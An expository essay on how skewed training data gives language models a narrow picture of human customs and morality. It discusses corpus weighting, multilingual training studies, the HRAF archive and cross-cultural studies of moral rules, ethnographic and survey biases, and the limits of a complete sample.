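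Excuses also tend to treat a custom as everyone's opinion. Nearly a quarter of the people surveyed in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model that deferred to "the Tajik view" out of respect for their culture would side with the majority against them. Training data is skewed within countries as well as between them, because the people a custom harms often have the least schooling and the fewest chances to publish. Text from inside a society can therefore overstate how contented its members are.

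The same model could easily make both mistakes. It may condemn the mother based on its default picture of parents when nobody names a society, then excuse her when the teacher adds that the family lives in rural Kenya, because older children often look after babies there. Researchers could test for this by writing versions of the story with and without a country, and separately changing the distance to the field, the hours the mother is away and whether the girl still goes to school. If a model's verdict changed with the country's name but hardly at all with the distance, it would be judging the mother by where she lives rather than by how she cares for her son.

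## Correcting the sample, and the limits of doing so

Pollsters often end up with a lopsided sample and correct it by weighting. If pensioners are twice as common in a poll as in the country, each pensioner's answer is counted as half an answer. A developer could treat a corpus the same way, weighting each group's text by the group's share of humanity divided by its share of the corpus.

The invented table below does this for 10,000 accounts of where infants sleep, each by a different parent.

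| Group | Share of humanity | Accounts | Weight of each account | Accounts with infants sleeping apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 8,000 | 0.19 | 90% |
| B | 45% | 1,980 | 2.3 | 10% |
| C | 30% | 20 | 150 | 20% |
| D | 10% | 0 | none possible | unknown |

Without weights, 74% of the accounts describe infants sleeping apart. Weighting lowers the figure for groups A to C to 27%, a large improvement. But this estimate depends heavily on group C, where each account counts as much as 800 accounts from group A. Only four of C's 20 parents described infants sleeping apart, and with so few accounts the true share in C could easily be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

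Survey statisticians estimate how much weighting reduces precision by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is about 176, so the 10,000 weighted accounts give roughly the same precision as 176 accounts drawn at random.

The nearest equivalent to a large weight in training is showing the model the same document many times. If a model saw each of C's accounts 800 times for every time it saw one from A, it would probably memorize those 20 households without learning much about how other people in C live. Weighting also magnifies the influence of whoever happened to write. If C's 20 parents are all schoolteachers in the capital, the weighted corpus will present their habits as those of 30% of humanity. In Meng's formula, this kind of weighting can remove the part of the correlation that comes from differences between groups, but not the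 part that arises within them.

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of group D, because no accounts from it exist. Depending on what parents in D do, the figure for all humanity could be from 24% to 34%. A statistician might assume that D resembles C, but could not test that assumption without accounts from D. The same problem applies to everyone who lived before writing.

Some gaps exist only because nobody has collected the pages. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses for it to copy. In 2026 it also released a test for language-recognition software. Volunteers and partner organizations labeled more than 350,000 lines of text in 109 languages for the test. These efforts should help find and identify existing pages, but they can't recover what nobody wrote down.

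### Whether a new language brings new norms

Adding languages to the training text might change what a model treats as normal, or it might only let the model say the same things in another language. Comparing existing models can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways, so Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 small models for *Double Trouble* (2026). Some learned only English, and others English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian.

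They then compared where the models placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. A wedding dress might be nearer to white in one model and to red in another. Two models can store the same relations between words in differently oriented spaces, so the researchers first rotated one model's representations to match the other's on 3,000 common words. They tested the match only on words they had not used for the rotation.

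In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual model differed from the English-only model by more than two English-only models with different random starting points typically differed from each other. This held even when both models had seen the same amount of English. Different second languages could also move the same concept in opposite directions. So a second language can change how a model represents English words. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not test what the models wrote, and they trained only one model for each bilingual condition. They also acknowledge that the languages may just have competed for capacity in such small models, which would move concepts without teaching a model anyone's customs.

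In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) examined what larger models write. They asked three Google models and three OpenAI models to imagine the opinions of randomly chosen people, using prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that named no country. They then compared the share of imagined people in favor of each topic with the share in real surveys.

Google's models matched the surveys better as their language skills improved. OpenAI's did so only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse. When the prompts were in Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three did the equivalent in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The trends are uncertain because there were only three models from each company, and their answers varied a lot when the researchers repeated a question. But the Dutch results are a good reason not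 to expect that prompting a model in a language will make its answers match the norms of that language's speakers.

Prompting a model in a local language may still draw out useful knowledge that a simple test score hides. Suppose a model answers 80% of general questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, while on questions about Kenyan life it scores 50% in English and 45% in Swahili. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 on the Kenyan questions, which suggests that the model has better access to facts about Kenya in Swahili, even though its Swahili scores are lower on both sets. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) makes this comparison more carefully and finds such an advantage in nearly every setting it tests. This fits the small gains from local-language prompts in the study of everyday manners.

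A text's subject seems to matter more than its language. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) reports that further training in English, aimed at particular cultures' values, improved models' answers to questions in those cultures' languages. *CultureScope* (2025), which covers Spanish and Chinese cultures, finds that models need cultural knowledge as well as knowledge of the language, and that longer reasoning does not reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions from native sources and found that retrieving documents brought only limited and uneven gains on obscure cultural facts.

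Training on more languages can therefore improve what a model knows about each society. But the answer it gives when nobody names a society also depends on how it weighs the different societies, and on how developers train it after pretraining. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) argues from earlier studies that this later training often pulls models back towards dominant norms.

### Counting societies instead of pages

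For a natural history, the range of ways people live matters more than how many people live in each way. An anthropologist studying how human beings raise children would not choose societies by how much they publish, and she might not choose them by population either. India and China together hold about a third of humanity, so a sample weighted by population would draw about a third of its cases from them and include very few foragers.

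Two collections help anthropologists study that range. The Human Relations Area Files, or HRAF, began at Yale University in 1949. It is an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how particular peoples live. Its staff label each paragraph by subject, so a researcher can find everything it holds on a topic such as ethics. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which George Murdock and Douglas White published in 1969, is the list of societies that Barry and Paxson used for their figures on where infants sleep. It describes each society at a particular place and date. It also has missing data, and the code for loyalty to the local community covers only 83 of its 186 societies.

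Anthropologists chose these societies partly to limit what they call Galton's problem. In the 1880s Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent cases. If five neighboring peoples all inherited a custom from the same ancestors, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. If a sample of 60 societies consists of 12 such groups of five, and the correlation between members of a group is 0.5, the sample provides as much evidence as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 20, independent societies.

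All five societies do have the custom, so the record of it is correct. But Galton's problem weakens the inference that people adopt the custom because human life requires it, since they may only have inherited it. The web has the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of pages may repeat one article.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used HRAF to test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. This is close to Foot's reason for thinking that human beings need justice. The theory predicts that people everywhere will think it good to help their family, help their group, return favors, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed goods fairly and respect other people's property.

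The researchers used 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each one, HRAF had at least 1,200 pages and work by a trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality, and two of them read every paragraph for signs that people considered any of the seven kinds of behavior good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the paragraphs they picked out.

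The readers recorded 962 such judgments, and 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. No society in the sample rejected any of the seven rules outright.

This is good evidence that the rules are widespread, but it is weaker than 961 out of 962 suggests. The instructions let readers count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made favorable results easy to find. The evidence also varied greatly by rule. Readers found respect for property in 90% of the societies, but fair division in only nine, or 15%. Even if 28% of all societies rejected fair division, nine independent ones chosen at random would all approve of it about one time in twenty.

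The other 51 societies may have had the rule too. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven rules, so a missing rule may only mean that no ethnographer wrote about it.

The theory may also leave out parts of morality. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that it neglects disgust, which other psychologists connect with ideas of purity. Critics of the 2019 study pointed to strong moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead that are hard to explain as rules for cooperating. Curry and his colleagues replied that the theory might yet explain many of these views. But the study couldn't have found any additional moral rules, because the researchers looked only for the theory's seven.

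### Counting words in 256 societies

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended this work to almost the whole archive and is the closest thing yet to a machine-built natural history of human morality. Instead of having people read the texts, the researchers used a computer to count words. They drew up 14 lists, one of virtues and one of vices for each of the seven rules. They began with words that they and five colleagues thought of, added related words from a lexical database, and removed the mistakes. For example, the database included the male genitals as a meaning of "member", as well as someone who belongs to a group. The finished lists include "clan" and "cousinly" under family, and "cowardly" and "miser" under the vices opposed to heroism.

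The program then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that came from each pair of lists. It went through 9,653 paragraphs that HRAF had labeled as ethics, about 1.6 million words from 256 of the archive's 331 societies. The other 75 societies had no such paragraphs, so they are real examples of group D.

Alfano and colleagues checked the counts against the human readers' decisions for the original 60 societies. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

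| Rule | Readers, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Returning favors | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Heroism | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The word count found fairness in nearly four times as many societies as the readers did. The gap for heroism arose partly because the word lists included generosity, while the readers had looked only for bravery.

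For single paragraphs, the method agreed with the readers about 80% of the time. But that level of agreement is easy to reach, because any given rule is absent from most paragraphs. Readers found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The word count flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, and the readers agreed on 110 of them.

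Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates. They argue that because the word scores were similar in the 60 societies and the other 196, the size of the error, and therefore the true frequency of the rules, should be similar too. That is possible, but equal scores could also come from different mixtures of correct and mistaken hits. Someone would have to read a sample of paragraphs from the 196 societies to find out.

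The regional differences were small. A society's region accounted for less than 6% of the variation in any score. This fits the theory, but for each pair of word lists, at least half of the paragraphs contained no words from either list, which left little variation for region to explain.

Word counts can show which moral topics ethnographers wrote about, quickly and by the same procedure everywhere, but not what people thought about those topics. Alfano and colleagues point out that "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. In one of their examples, an ethnographer writes that the !Kung San of southern Africa have no ideal of honor or of brave, aggressive masculinity. Words like "brave" presumably raise the passage's score for heroism, even though the ethnographer's point is that the !Kung do not admire fighters.

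A natural history also has to explain what a practice is for, which counting single words cannot do. A current language model could do better because it can follow an explanation, and it can also recognize when a text denies something. But where a description is thin, the model might fill the gaps from its own picture of human beings, which the archive was supposed to correct. One precaution would be to require the model to cite the sentence that supports each claim.

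Another approach is to draw the categories from the people described. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from traditional lists of acts that were thought to bring divine punishment, and looks for groupings in them without fixing the categories beforehand. This could reveal an eighth moral rule that a preset list of seven would miss, at least in societies that left taboo lists.

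### Who wrote the ethnographies

Even a perfect reader of HRAF would learn mainly what visitors wrote about the societies they visited. Alfano and colleagues note that the archive consists mostly of descriptions of other people's morals, written in English, and they could not use it to compare men with women or rich with poor within a society.

Many ethnographers also worked under colonial rule. E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Nuer of Sudan in the 1930s at the request of a colonial government that had recently sent troops against them. People in that position have good reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger. The ethnographers were often men, and they often learned about a society from its men. Bronisław Malinowski made the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, famous for the exchanges of valuables between men. When Annette Weiner worked there in the 1970s, she found that women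 controlled their own form of wealth, skirts and bundles of banana leaves, which they gave away in large quantities after a death. Malinowski had paid little attention to this wealth, although it was not hidden.

The descriptions are also old. Half of the sources for the 60-society study appeared before about 1967, and the earliest dates from 1704. Ethnographers traditionally write in the present tense, so a report on how some Nuer lived ninety years ago describes how the Nuer "live". Natural-historical judgments have the same grammar, so a model could easily mistake a dated report for a timeless truth about a people, or about human beings.

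Researchers who turn ethnographies into databases may add errors of their own. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment, lists systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative choices of societies, and outdated coding schemes. One such scheme counted a god as moralizing only if it was also a creator.

The archive is still useful despite these faults, because its writers recorded ways of life that hardly appear on the web and many of their errors differ from the web's. When a missionary's report, a later ethnography and a grandmother's blog all describe older children minding babies, their agreement is much better evidence than a thousand pages from one country.

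### Asking the people described

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about their own lives. The combined World Values Survey and European Values Study covers 92 countries, with samples chosen to match each country's adults in gender, age and education, among other things. Such a survey needs far smaller weights per person than web data does.

National averages can still mislead. *Moral Universalism* used representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries to study how far people think they owe strangers the same treatment as those close to them. It found large differences within countries as well as between them. A model that replaced its single picture of people with 60 national ones would still misdescribe many people in each country.

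Surveys also miss people. Household samples usually leave out prisoners and homeless people, and interviewers often can't reach war zones or speak every local language. Children rarely take part, and infants can't, even on questions where they have the most at stake, such as where they sleep. A wife may answer differently if her husband is listening. Researchers also choose the questions, and one like "At what age did you leave your parents' home?" can build one society's expectations into everyone's answers.

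Members of a society could instead review what a model writes about them, or about people in general. Suppose a model writes that human parents leave their infants only with other adults. A reviewer from a farming village could reply that eight-year-old girls there look after babies every day, while the mothers stay within earshot. Exceptions alone never refute a natural-historical judgment, but her reply also gives a reason to think that the practice works, and so that the exception is not a defect. The second reef gave the jellyfish expert a similar reason.

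Each society would need more than one reviewer. Eriksson and colleagues mention an American study in which language models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most individual Americans did, so a person can easily be wrong about what her neighbors think. The people easiest to recruit are likely to be young, educated and online, and may know village life only from visits to their grandparents. Community leaders may prefer to show outsiders an ideal version of their customs. To learn how sibling care works, a developer should also ask the sisters who do it, and record where they disagree with their mothers instead of averaging the answers.

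Reviewers can miss errors too, because a sentence about "people" that fits their own society will look right to them. An American might see nothing odd in "human beings leave home when they grow up". Each general claim therefore needs reviewers from many unrelated societies. If a claim is false in one society in ten, reviewers from 20 independent societies have an 88% chance of including at least one who can object. If the 20 are related closely enough to be equivalent to only eight independent societies (Galton's problem), the chance falls to 57%.

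Developers could also recruit a wider range of people to rate models' answers. Rystrøm and colleagues point to PRISM, which collects the preferences of a diverse group of people who talked with language models, though mostly in English. Such raters might keep later training from strengthening one society's default, as long as developers did not simply follow the majority of raters.

### What a complete sample would leave open

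Suppose all these corrections worked, and a model had an accurate description of every society, with every group inside it fairly represented. That description would show that many peoples have settled their quarrels by feud and that some count revenge as a duty, so there would be no excuse for the model's output to say that human beings settle their quarrels in court.

An AI with a complete sample would still have to work out whether feuding is a sound way for human beings to live. The number of societies that feud can't settle this, because Foot's standard doesn't depend on what most people do. Asking the people involved may not settle it either. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of Montenegrin tribes whose members badly wanted a feud among them to end, yet deeply respected a clan that stubbornly kept trying to even the score. A complete sample would include both attitudes in the right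 proportions.

Some of Foot's defenders hold that any description of human life is already evaluative. If they are right, a better sample gives the model more people's evaluations, but the model must still choose between them when they conflict. In the case of feuding, the choice depends on how it helps people who need to rely on one another and how it harms them, including the children who inherit the quarrel. Better evidence from more societies would help a model answer those questions, but no set of weights can determine how much a clan's honor should count against a child's life.
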